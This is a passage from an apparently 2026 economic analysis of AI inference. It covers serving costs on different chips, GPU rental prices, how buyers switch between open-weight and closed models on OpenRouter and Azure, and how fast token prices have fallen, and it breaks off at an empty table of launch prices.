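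Many large models are mixtures of experts, which means that each token uses only a few of the model's sections. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 49 billion for any one token, according to Quilici and colleagues. This cuts the arithmetic about 33-fold. It doesn't cut the fetching by nearly as much, because different users' tokens need different sections. If each token uses one section in 32, Erdil's formula gives the share of sections that a batch needs on average:

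- a batch of 1 needs 3 per cent;
- a batch of 32 needs 64 per cent;
- a batch of 128 needs 98 per cent.

A host running such a model needs many more users to spread the fetching over. The calculation that gave a best batch size of 303 for Llama 3 8B gives about 10,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In practice, chips run out of memory long before reaching that batch size, because they also store information about each user's text.

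That stored information, which engineers call the KV cache, makes long conversations expensive because the chip has to read what it stored about every earlier token each time it writes a new one. Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text, the chip reads 36 gigabytes to write one new token. On an H100 at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. A larger batch doesn't lower this cost, because each user has a different conversation. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, so the same reading costs about $1. A lab can therefore cut its serving costs by designing a model that stores less per token, as well as by buying better chips.

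Software can also cut costs a lot. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so several tokens share one fetch of the parameters. Erdil calculates this raises output by 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B, and doubles it for the 405-billion-parameter version, at the same cost per token. Providers can store parameters less precisely too. In Erdil's model, moving Llama 3 70B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens. The lower precision can make answers worse, and customers may not know a host has done it.

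For agents, the biggest saving comes from cached input. In Quilici and colleagues' recordings of real coding sessions, a typical request to DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. On B300 chips serving 384 sessions at once, about 92 per cent of the input came from the cache. If the provider sends a session to a machine that doesn't hold its cached input, that machine has to process all of it again. In one test with the model MiniMax M3, sending sessions to the wrong machines cut the cached share of input to 29 per cent, when 96 per cent was possible. For a request of 100,000 tokens, that means processing 71,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

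When reuse works well, the cost per million tokens becomes tiny, since it averages over input, output and cached text. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* gives these figures for a speed of 50 tokens a second per user:

| Model | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia GB300 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion parameters) | $0.004 | $0.006 | $0.006 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | $0.011 | $0.011 | $0.018 |
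| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | $0.103 | $0.038 | $0.063 |

Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are about the same size. If they are right, a million tokens of agent traffic for a frontier model cost between 4 and 11 cents to serve on hardware like this. The table gives minimum costs, since it assumes full machines and the chip prices a large cloud company pays. SemiAnalysis also warns that its figures understate the cost of setups that process prompts and generate answers on separate chips, because it doesn't count every chip they use.

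### Where bigger providers save money, and where the savings stop

A provider with more customers can fill larger batches. Zhuang and colleagues ran 2,993 medical requests through one of their own models on two A800s and varied how many they processed at once. The job cost 61 cents with 8 at a time, 36 cents with 16 and 19 cents with 64. Going from 64 to 128 saved only 2 cents more and cut each user's speed from 13 tokens a second to 7.

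Once its batches are full, a provider grows by adding identical machines, each of which produces tokens at the same cost. Large models reach that point later than small ones, but still at a modest size. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, Kimi K2.5 on GB200 chips reached its lowest cost at about 1,200 simultaneous requests. Based on SemiAnalysis' hourly figures, a full rack of 72 GB300 chips costs about $1.5 million a year to own and run. A host could therefore fill a few racks with one popular model for less than a hundredth of what a leading lab spends on research computing.

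Getting enough traffic for each model is harder. When 20 hosts sell the same open-weight model, they split its traffic, while a lab that keeps its parameters private gets all of its model's traffic except what it shares with its cloud partners. The problem is worse for hosts that offer dozens of models, because unpopular ones run with small batches.

Bigger providers also have steadier demand. Suppose each customer needs one chip on average, and that this need varies by about one chip, independently of other customers. A provider with 100 such customers needs roughly 120 chips to meet demand nearly all the time, so it uses 83 per cent of its capacity. A provider with 10,000 customers needs about 10,200 chips and uses 98 per cent, which makes its cost per token 15 per cent lower. Growing beyond 10,000 customers could save only another 2 per cent.

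Many customers work the same hours, so their demand tends to rise and fall together. A host that serves mainly American businesses still has idle chips at night, however many customers it has. Selling in other time zones helps, as does discounting work that can wait, which Anthropic does with its half-price bulk rate. Labs, unlike hosts, can also use quiet hours for research.

Engineering is a fixed cost, so it also favours large providers. A team that costs $10 million a year adds $1 per million tokens for a provider that sells 10 trillion tokens a year, but only 1 cent for one that sells 1,000 trillion, and growing beyond that saves almost nothing.

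Such teams can lower costs a great deal, though. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, better software made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 per cent cheaper to serve on B300 chips, and 40 per cent cheaper on AMD's MI355X, than in the first half of October 2026. A provider that missed those changes could have been paying twice as much per token on the same chips.

Smaller firms get much of this work for free. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements that developers made to open-source serving software using the team's benchmark as a guide. Any host can use these improvements, which lowers costs for everyone who runs popular open-weight models. Labs with unusual private models have to do more of the work on their own, but they also keep the results to themselves.

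Serving at larger scale therefore lowers the cost per token, but only up to a point. A host with one busy model can get close to the lowest possible cost per token on a given chip. Larger cost differences between providers come from which chips they use and how much they pay for them.

### Buying chips, renting them or designing them

Nvidia charges more for newer chips, so they cost more per hour, but usually less per token. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate that a chip from Nvidia's new Rubin generation costs its owner $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for a GB200. When running DeepSeek R1, the GB200 still cost about 1.5 times as much per token as Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and three times as much at 200. The cloud company CoreWeave took the Rubin measurements on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not checked them.

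Nvidia advertises much larger gains. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* repeats the company's figures for the GB300, which cost $2.65 an hour, compared with $1.41 for the older H200, but supposedly made tokens 35 times cheaper. Nvidia also claims that Rubin produces up to 30 times as much per megawatt as the GB300 for agent traffic at 160 tokens a second per user. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin produced about twice as much as the GB300 up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as much around 200. The two tests used different models and tasks, so both could be accurate. But Nvidia's "up to" figures tend to come from speeds the older chip can barely reach, where any newer chip looks far better.

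A cheaper chip doesn't always produce cheaper tokens. SemiAnalysis estimates that AMD's MI355X costs its owner $1.50 an hour, about a third less than Nvidia's GB300. The MI355X was the cheapest option in some of Quilici and colleagues' tests. But in one test of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token. At that gap, AMD's chips would have cost more per token even if AMD had given them away, because the buyer would still pay for the data centre and electricity. Quilici and colleagues attribute the gap to AMD's software, which can improve.

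Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) compared the seventh generation, Ironwood, with two Nvidia chips in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second, input and output combined, and Nvidia's B200 processed 8,903.

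The formula at the start of this section gives a cost of 5.4 cents per million tokens for the B200, which produces 32 million tokens an hour at $1.73. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour, so its 34 million tokens an hour cost 3.1 cents per million. Outside buyers pay Google more for the same chip. The tests imply that it costs them about $1.21 an hour, or 3.6 cents per million tokens, still a third less than the B200.

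The advantage shrinks under other conditions. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost an outside buyer 18 cents on Ironwood and 22 cents on Nvidia's B200. Ironwood can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so Nvidia's chips stay ahead for customers who accept 4-bit precision. Nvidia's GB300 produced about 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times when it used separate chips for reading prompts and writing output, which the public TPU software couldn't yet do well. The tests covered one model, and Google's engineers helped tune them.

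Ironwood works best with models that fit its design. It multiplies numbers in blocks 256 wide, but one part of Llama 3 8B's calculations is only 128 wide, so that part wastes half the chip's arithmetic capacity. Google can avoid this by designing Gemini and its chips together. Other labs can also design their models for TPUs, and Anthropic has reason to, since it has committed to more than a million of them. A host that runs other people's models has to run them as they were designed.

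Amazon also makes its own AI chip, Trainium. Amazon's cost advantage is much harder to judge than Google's because SemiAnalysis' tests had covered only Nvidia, AMD and Google chips by September 2026.

Designing a chip makes sense only for companies that need a great many of them. If the design costs $1 billion and the chips run for five years, it adds 2 cents per chip-hour when spread over a million chips, but 46 cents when spread over 50,000. An extra 46 cents would use up most of the 70-cent gap between Google's hourly cost and the B200's. The companies that can save money this way are mostly the ones that already run the largest data centres.

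### Other companies' profits are part of the cost

The estimates so far are for companies that own their chips. Many providers rent them, and renting became much more expensive in 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports rents from the trading platform Ornn in early September. The table compares them with SemiAnalysis' estimates of what the same chips cost a large cloud company to own and run.

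| Chip | Owner's cost per hour | Rent per hour | Rent as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | $3.28 | 2.8 |
| H200 | $1.22 | $4.56 | 3.7 |
| B200 | $1.73 | $6.75 | 3.9 |

At that rent, the B200's tokens in the Qwen3.5 test cost 21 cents per million instead of 5.4 cents. Electricity accounts for half a cent of each figure. A host that rents its chips could therefore charge about four times the owner's cost and make no profit.

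The rent also matters to providers that own their chips. A company that could rent out a B200 for $6.75 an hour gives up that income when it uses the chip to sell tokens. It therefore has little reason to sell them for less than 21 cents per million, even though they cost it 5.4 cents to produce. While chips are scarce, the minimum price of tokens is closer to the cost of producing them on rented chips than to the owner's cost.

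GPU rents can change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, as supply caught up. Contract prices rose from $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026, and SemiAnalysis listed H100s without a contract as sold out from February. Tunguz found that the rent for a B200 more than doubled, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. 정 attributes the demand for old H100s to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips.

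Rental prices for AI chips vary widely. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs found in September that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged between $6.88 and $14.24 an hour for chips without a contract, while smaller specialist clouds charged between $1.99 and $6.79. A host that signed a long contract in 2025 may pay less than half what a rival that started in 2026 pays for the same chip.

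GPU owners also pay for their suppliers' profits. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 per cent for its financial year ending in January 2025, and its data-centre revenue has since reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. If two-thirds of a B200's $1.73 hourly cost goes on Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia's margin is still about 75 per cent, then roughly 87 cents of that hourly cost is Nvidia's gross profit, more than five times the cost of the electricity.

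Google's Ironwood TPU does about as much work as Nvidia's B200 in the Qwen3.5 test and costs Google 40 per cent less per hour. The chips differ in other ways, but much of the saving probably comes from not paying Nvidia's profit margin. Google still has to pay TSMC to make the chips and other companies to make the memory. Only a few companies produce high-bandwidth memory, and each of Nvidia's new Rubin chips has 288 gigabytes of it, so a shortage would raise costs for Nvidia, Google and their customers.

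The cost of compute includes these profits, so it partly depends on prices that other sellers have chosen. If Nvidia faced stronger competition, or if chips became plentiful and rents fell back towards the owner's cost, tokens could become several times cheaper to produce without any improvement in technology. If shortages got worse, renters' token costs could rise even as chips and software improved, which is roughly what happened to companies renting B200s between March and September 2026.

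### When power is scarce

Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but a data centre can use only as much as its grid connection allows. Quilici and colleagues think labs can get money more easily than power, and they list output per megawatt among the factors labs consider when choosing chips.

In Ibarra and colleagues' figures, Rubin chips serving each user 300 tokens a second produced about 96,000 output tokens a second per megawatt, or 347 million an hour. A megawatt-hour costs $80 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity comes to 23 cents per million output tokens. If the provider makes $1 per million tokens after paying for everything except electricity, each megawatt-hour brings in $347. The provider would gain from buying more power even at four times the usual price, but it can't buy more if its grid connection is full.

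A provider short of power cares more about output per megawatt than about the price of the chip. It may replace working chips early, because an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to produce more tokens. Token prices could stay well above serving cost until new power arrives, as they could in a chip shortage.

In 2026 chips seem to have been at least as scarce as power. H100 rental prices rose, even though H100s produce far fewer tokens per megawatt than newer chips. If power had been the only limit, companies would have had little use for them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that rents an H100 is also renting a place in a data centre with the power to run it.

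## How readily buyers switch between models

The markup a provider can charge over its costs depends on whether customers switch when a similar model is cheaper. If they regard models as interchangeable, most should switch.

Demirer and colleagues checked this against records from two places where businesses buy tokens, OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenRouter publishes the daily use of each model on its marketplace. Its customers are mostly app developers, many at start-ups, and in late 2025 they used nearly half their tokens for programming. The Azure records list the models each customer used up to June 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft. Azure's AI service processed about as many tokens in one quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did all year, but it offered fewer models, and most of the widely used ones were OpenAI's.

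### Cheaper models that buyers passed over

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of models of equal quality, using a score that combines eight public tests of science, coding, mathematics and other skills. Across 152 models, open-weight ones cost 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score, after allowing for age, maker and other features (85 to 91 per cent in other versions of the calculation). At that gap, the open-weight equivalent of a closed model priced at $2 per million tokens costs 26 cents.

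Most buyers still chose closed models. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open-weight models consistently had less than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, but in their weekly figures the share rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI such as Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programming. Some buyers had therefore chosen open-weight models for their low price, and switched when a closed model offered one.

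The leading providers on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic had half of the tokens early in the year, Google had just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after August. The ten most used models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of tokens, and none of them existed in February.

Businesses on Azure seem more settled. In mid-2025 slightly more than half of them used only one model in a given month, down from three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several sent more than 90 per cent of their tokens to one, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others. But a firm that used GPT on Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic would look loyal in these records. A firm that uses one model at a time can also replace it every few months, so it may still be easy to win over.

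Few buyers wanted the best model for everything. In December 2025, at least nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the combined tests, while the best scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the strongest models and translators the weakest. People working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those with legal questions paid 16 cents. The law firm in the earlier example, which gladly paid extra for a better model, was not typical of legal users on OpenRouter.

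Buyers did switch to better models over time. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. In the journal version of the study, quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer and colleagues explain that firms used falling prices to buy better models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed.

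### Whether new models take customers from rivals

Fradkin studied usage on OpenRouter after three model releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model hardly changed. Anthropic's customers seem to have upgraded without considering other providers. They weren't choosing on price or test scores, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 per cent on a popular coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 per cent.

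Google's releases looked different. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of those models lost users at the same time. Fradkin concludes that the model expanded the market.

That conclusion is less secure than the one about Claude, because OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during the three months he studied, and new customers may have joined for other reasons. In a market growing that fast, a rival can also lose business by growing more slowly, without its use falling. Demirer and colleagues later found a similar pattern, in which demand for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 levelled off as use of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew.

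In a student thesis at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found a similar divide between open and closed models. He sorted the most used models into 20 products, such as one lab's flagship models, and followed them for 27 weeks from August 2025. He estimated that a 10 per cent rise in one product's price increases use of another product by about 1.3 per cent if both are open or both are closed, and by less than 0.1 per cent if one is open and the other closed.

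By this estimate, open-weight models compete mainly with each other, and so do closed ones. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 49. Because the prices of individual models rarely changed in Lisk's data, much of the variation he relied on came from the mix of models within each product. His estimate also covers only the period up to February 2026, before open-weight models took most of OpenRouter's tokens.

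### One host, one lab or the whole market

The number of sellers that can survive depends on the market's price elasticity, as Cournot's rule showed. The best-known estimate for AI, the 1.11 in Demirer and colleagues' working paper, instead measures how sales shift between hosts selling the same open-weight model on the same day. When one host's price fell by 1 per cent relative to the others, its sales of that model rose by about 1.1 per cent, with a margin of error running from about 0.7 to 1.5. They couldn't make the same estimate for closed models, because every seller of a closed model charges nearly the same price.

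An elasticity of 1.1 is low for an identical product. A seller that maximises profit has a gross margin of 1 divided by its own elasticity, which would be about 90 per cent here. Hosts seem to earn far less. Ryaboy's ceiling of 20 per cent would fit an elasticity of about 5. Differences in speed and reliability between hosts explain part of the gap between 1.1 and 5, and customers probably respond more to a price change over several months than overnight.

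Demand across the whole market must be less elastic than demand for a single host, because a host that cuts its price takes many of its new tokens from other hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices raise total spending on tokens in the short run. If lower prices also failed to raise spending over several years, a few large labs could charge high margins. But firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI, and the growth in tokens suggests that the long-run response is much larger. The 2026 journal version uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract includes no elasticity estimate.

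In the summer of 2026, OpenAI provided a better test of how buyers respond to one lab's prices. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI halved the price of two new models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. Three days in, it also cut their list prices, bringing the total reduction to 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, a third model that launched the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose by only 11 per cent.

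The table compares these responses with the earlier estimates. The figures for Terra and Luna are calculated as if the larger discount had lasted throughout.

| Whose price changes | Price elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One host selling one open-weight model | 1.1 | Demirer and colleagues |
| One lab's models of one class, such as its flagships | 0.8 | Lisk |
| GPT 5.6 Terra, 60 per cent off | 1.9 | calculated from OpenRouter |
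| GPT 5.6 Luna, 90 per cent off | 1.1 | calculated from OpenRouter |

Lisk's estimate depends on how much AI he assumes people buy outside OpenRouter, and assuming they buy less raises it to 1.1. If the true value were below 1, every lab could increase its revenue by raising prices. The estimate is more likely to be too low, though labs may be holding prices down to win customers.

Spending on Terra more than doubled during the discount, while spending on Luna rose by about 40 per cent. Even when buyers respond strongly, a price cut can reduce the seller's profit. If OpenAI paid for the discounts itself, the extra sales of Terra raised its gross profit only if serving Terra cost less than 27 per cent of the original price. For Luna, the serving cost had to be below 3 per cent.

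During the discount, Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other labs. But most other labs' token counts also rose, with Anthropic the main exception. Much of the extra use was probably new work that customers wouldn't have given to any model at the old prices.

About 32 per cent of the customers who tried the discounted models were still using them in the six days after the offer ended. Total use was higher than during the offer, so the customers who stayed were large ones. They might not have stayed at Luna's launch price, though. Luna's list price cut was separate from the promotion, so they were probably still paying 80 per cent less than at launch.

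### The saving that buyers leave unclaimed

Nagle and Yue estimated the cost of buyers' reluctance to use open-weight models. For each closed model on OpenRouter in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2. They then calculated what buyers would have paid if they had switched entirely to these open-weight models.

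Switching models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the benchmark and the alternative chosen. Applying the middle estimate, 70.6 per cent, to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives $24.8 billion in savings that buyers missed in 2025. Other estimates of the market's size raised the figure to as much as $48.3 billion.

The $35.1 billion is the weakest part of this calculation. It is based on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Nagle and Yue treat the survey's mid-2025 figure of $8.6 billion as half a year's spending and project rapid growth in the second half. Demirer and colleagues, citing the same survey, say spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle. If those are annual rates, and growth continued at the same pace, buyers spent about $9.5 billion in 2025. The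 unclaimed saving would then be closer to $7 billion.

Nagle and Yue also price every input token at the full rate, ignoring the discount for cached input. If buyers had started moving 70 per cent of their spending, the closed labs would have cut their prices. The percentage is more informative than the dollar total because it shows how large the benefits of closed models would have to be to justify what people paid.

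Several explanations could account for it:

- **Quality that benchmarks miss.** One of Nagle and Yue's coding tests, LiveCodeBench, uses puzzles from programming competitions. Developers mostly use models to change large existing programs, which requires different skills. A closed model that loses on the puzzles may still be the better choice.
- **Trust and data rules.** The strongest open-weight models of 2025 came mostly from Chinese labs. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their queries even if they ran the model on their own machines. That fear confuses the maker of a model with the company hosting it. Other concerns are better founded, since a small host may not be able to compensate a customer when something goes wrong.
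- **Integration effort.** Changing models on OpenRouter takes little technical work, so connecting to a new one can't explain much there. Customers may still have to rewrite instructions they had tuned to one model and test everything again.
- **Inertia.** Some buyers don't know that a better and cheaper model exists. Nagle and Yue note that many could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model, so part of the unclaimed saving has nothing to do with openness.
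- **An unusual sample.** OpenRouter handled about 1 per cent of the market or less. Nagle and Yue argue that people who choose a marketplace built for switching should be more willing than others to try open-weight models, which would make the true reluctance greater. Their data also leave out firms that run models on their own machines.

Leadership on OpenRouter changed quickly, with users moving from Google to xAI within weeks, so unmeasured quality is a more likely reason than inertia for them to have paid extra. For large companies on Azure, inertia and the cost of retesting are more plausible. The reasons matter for future prices because some last longer than others. Misunderstandings about Chinese models can disappear in a year, but a real advantage on difficult work lasts as long as the lab stays ahead.

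### How far behind open-weight models are

Nagle and Yue also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability. For each week, they took the best closed model on a test of graduate-level science questions and counted the weeks until an open-weight model matched it. The average was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025.

Those averages understate how long a lab can charge a premium. If an open-weight model matches a closed one 26 weeks after the closed model's release, and no better closed model appears in between, the weekly counts run from 26 down to 1 and average about 13. An average of 13 weeks can therefore mean the lab had the better model for six months. It's also unclear whether the downward trend has continued, since the lag was slightly longer in 2026 than before in the Epoch AI estimates that Nicolas cited.

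How far Chinese models trail Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the test. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 80.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, against 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6, according to the news site Dataconomy. On *Claw-Eval*, where a model has to succeed every time, Opus 4.6 was 14 points ahead of the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo.

Small differences in accuracy between models matter more on long tasks. If a leading model gets 99 per cent of steps right, a follower gets 98 per cent, and one wrong step ruins the job, the leader's relative advantage in completing the job grows with the number of steps.

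| Steps in the task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% |

This widens the gap between scores but doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. If the follower reaches 99 per cent four months later, it catches up on short and long tasks in the same month. The lag would be longer on long tasks only if they differed in some other way.

On an easy test, where scores are close to the maximum, a follower can seem to have caught up when it hasn't. If a test has 100 questions, a model that can solve 93 per cent of such questions will by luck match or beat one that can solve 96 per cent about one time in five. Demirer and colleagues point out that models may also have seen some of a public test's questions in training.

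Followers may also learn some skills faster than others. A lab can use distillation to copy good answers to short questions, but a model probably needs a lot of practice on long tasks to work for hours without losing track, and that practice requires more computing power. Since agents now do much of the paid work, a lab could keep charging more for long tasks even after open-weight models had matched its own on the well-known tests. Customers whose agents do short, routine jobs would have no reason to pay the higher price.

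### Who had the tokens in 2026, and who had the money

Open-weight models became much more popular in 2026. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put their share of OpenRouter's tokens at about a third in late 2025. Chinese open-weight models had grown from as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. By April 2026, Chinese labs that release their models' weights accounted for more than half of the tokens processed by the platform's nine largest vendors, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

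Tunguz, an investor, puts the share of all open-weight models even higher, at 69.1 per cent of the tokens of named models in OpenRouter's public rankings. He adds that open-weight models are still only a fraction of all inference.

There is similar evidence from Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs a gateway giving developers access to many models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, while the average price per token fell by 23 per cent. Like OpenRouter, Vercel attracts developers who can change models easily, so neither figure is a good guide to what banks or hospitals do.

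Agents account for much of the change. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, compared with 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025. Agents sent 79 per cent of tokens by November, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. They reread so much text that one customer running them on a cheap model can use more tokens than thousands of people asking an expensive model short questions.

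A single model can also swing the totals. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week in early December 2026, even after a fall of 28 per cent, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Dataconomy reported that free offers have inflated some counts, including that of MiniMax M2.5.

Closed models have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. In Nagle and Yue's data for summer 2025, they had about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and 96 per cent of its revenue. Tunguz puts their share of tokens at 31 per cent, and Nicolas reports that in October 2026 they cost 6.2 times as much per token on average as open-weight models. Together, these figures give closed models about 73 per cent of spending. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not describe the same month, but it implies that open-weight models' share of spending grew from 4 per cent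 to around a quarter in little more than a year.

The price gap between closed and open-weight models didn't clearly close as buyers switched models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. It found no clear change in the gap since 2023, but the data are consistent with anything from a narrowing of 23 per cent a year to a widening of 86 per cent a year. The analysis doesn't adjust for model quality.

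Closed labs lost most of the tokens to open-weight models but kept most of the revenue. If buyers had seen the two kinds of model as interchangeable, closed labs would have had to cut their prices towards those of open-weight models or lose nearly all their customers. One explanation is that customers moved the work that a cheaper model could do well enough and kept paying closed labs for the rest. In that case, closed labs' revenue depends on how fast open-weight models become good enough for the remaining work.

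## How far and why prices have fallen

The price of any given level of ability has fallen steeply, as a much cheaper model can often do work that needed a frontier model a year earlier. But the price of the best model on sale has gone up and down without a clear trend.

### The price of a fixed ability

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a given level of AI performance was falling. It picked a score that a well-known model had reached on one of six standard tests, such as GPT-4's 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then listed each later model that reached that score at a new lowest price, and fitted a constant percentage rate of decline to those prices.

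GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, counting three input tokens for every output token. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score for 12 cents per million. A trend line fitted to the prices falls 40-fold a year, while comparing only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 26-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

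The 900-fold figure is the yearly fall in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. It depends on four prices over seven months, the last of which is Phi 4's 12 cents. Without Phi 4, the next models to pass that score more cheaply are DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same method gives roughly 150-fold a year. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because they use so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading.

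*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by calculating the cost of the whole test. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, on dates between April 2024 and November 2025. The table shows how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that had a better score or a lower price than every earlier model.

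| Test | Fall in cost per year | 90 per cent confidence interval | Prices used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The software test is the closest of the three to what coding agents do, but its estimate is the weakest. Its interval goes below 1, so the cost may have risen. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that weren't the best value of their time, the falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold. The cost of the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

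*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports much slower declines. It uses 62 hand-collected launch prices and sorts the models into three groups by price. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle one. In the most expensive group, a steady decline explained only 3 per cent of the variation.

These rates are weak evidence about the price of a fixed level of ability, because the calculation doesn't hold quality constant. Sorting by price also hides some of the decline, since a model line that gets cheap enough moves to another group. The paper also sorts inconsistently. Its definitions list GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens, as an example of the expensive group, but its results use GPT-4 as the starting point for the middle group.

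The paper also claims that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. OpenAI launched GPT-4o that month at a sixth of GPT-4's input price, and DeepSeek-V2 launched at 14 cents. But the author tested every possible date, chose the one with the strongest break, and reported a 0.5 per cent probability that the break was due to chance. That figure would be right only if he had chosen the date in advance, because searching through many dates makes a strong-looking break more likely. Also, only 16 of the prices come from before May 2024.

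Epoch AI's data support a looser version of the claim. The median rate of decline increased from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when Epoch AI used only prices from January 2024 onwards. Prices probably did fall faster in 2024, but neither dataset can establish in which month the decline sped up or why.

Gundlach and colleagues' range of 5-fold to 10-fold a year is the best supported of these estimates, because it accounts for the number of tokens that models use. Altman's tenfold figure is at the top of that range. In its July announcement of price cuts, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI claimed that its small model Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6 per cent of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI chose the comparison to advertise Luna, so the typical fall was probably smaller.

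### The price of the best model

The table shows what some of the leading models cost at launch, per million tokens.

| Launch | Model | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
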